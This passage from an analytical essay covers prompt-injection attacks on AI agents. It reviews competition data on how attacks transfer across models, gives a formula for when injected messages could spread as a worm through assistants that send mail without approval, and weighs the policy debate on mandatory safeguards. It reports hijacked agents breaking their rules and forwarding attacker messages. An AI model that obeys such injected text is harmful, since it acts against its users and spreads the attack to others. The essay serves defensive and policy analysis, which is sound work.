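Two competitions give some evidence that the same attack can work across different models and tasks. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) found that most attacks were specific to one model and one goal, but some worked widely with little change. A single injection led Gemini 1.5 Flash to break its rules in 58 percent of the test scenarios and worked on models from two other companies in 33 percent. These models are now old. In the later competition by Dziemian and colleagues, some strategies carried over to 21 of the 41 scenarios and to several model families.

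Participants in that competition could see what worked on one model and try it on another, which may exaggerate how well attacks transfer. They also saw the conversation in advance and knew which tool call they needed. The researchers released 95 attacks that worked on the open-weight model Qwen but on no closed model, so attacks don't always transfer. A criminal who writes to thousands of assistants would also face different tools, filters and permissions. One attack on many agents is plausible, but it would probably work on some and fail on others.

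Whether such an attack could become a worm depends on a simple product. Suppose each hijacked assistant sends the attacker's message to *c* contacts. A share *a* of those contacts have an assistant that can send mail without approval, and the message fools a share *s* of these assistants. On average, each hijacked assistant then hijacks

R = c × a × s

others. If *R* is above 1 the attack grows, and if it is below 1 it dies out. With 200 contacts, 10 percent of them with such an assistant and a success rate of 1 percent, *R* is 0.2. If the success rate is 10 percent, *R* is 2 and the number of victims doubles with each round.

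The values are illustrative, and the formula ignores overlap between victims' contacts. Still, it suggests that defences that stop most, but not all, attacks could prevent a worm, even though they wouldn't stop a patient thief who wants one company's price list. Requiring approval before sending would also help by lowering *a*. As agents become more common and more independent, *a* will rise, so *s* will have to keep falling to compensate.

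Together, these differences make a ten-minute outbreak like Slammer less likely than a long series of separate thefts like those carried out through SQL injection. This is an inference, because nobody has seen either happen with agents. If it is right, there may never be a single dramatic incident that persuades a chief executive to stop feature work.

### Where the sides really part

Few people in this debate think that prompt injection is solved, and even those who worry about excess caution want better security. They disagree partly about when attackers will seriously turn to agents. The criminal tools and the file in the Downloads folder suggest that this has begun. But Google found mostly crude injections on the web, and the Binance thieves succeeded with a fake job interview. Many criminals have little reason to learn new methods while the old ones still make money.

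They also disagree about whether partial security is good enough, and they may both be right about the attackers they have in mind. Dziemian and colleagues measured attack success rates from 0.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. For every model, the number of successful attacks rose roughly in line with the number of attempts, with no sign that participants were running out of ideas. The lower rate is reassuring to someone worried about mass fraud, because most victims would escape, but not to someone worried about spies, because a spy will keep trying.

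How much usefulness to give up depends on what the agent does. According to the Technology Policy Institute, Princeton researchers told NIST that critical infrastructure needs reliability of 99.9 to 99.999 percent. A sales office can tolerate much lower reliability. Some companies will accept strict rules and a narrow agent that does one job well.

The sharpest political disagreement is over whether to make safeguards mandatory. Trade associations asked NIST for voluntary guidance. Mahmood points out that under such guidance, a developer that pays for strong safeguards when its rivals don't has less to spend on competing with them. A rule for everyone would remove that disadvantage, though it could shut out small developers. Earlier crises offer little evidence on whether binding rules would work, because hardly any applied to private companies during the years of the worms, and the bank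 deadlines before 2000 dealt with a problem that had no attacker.
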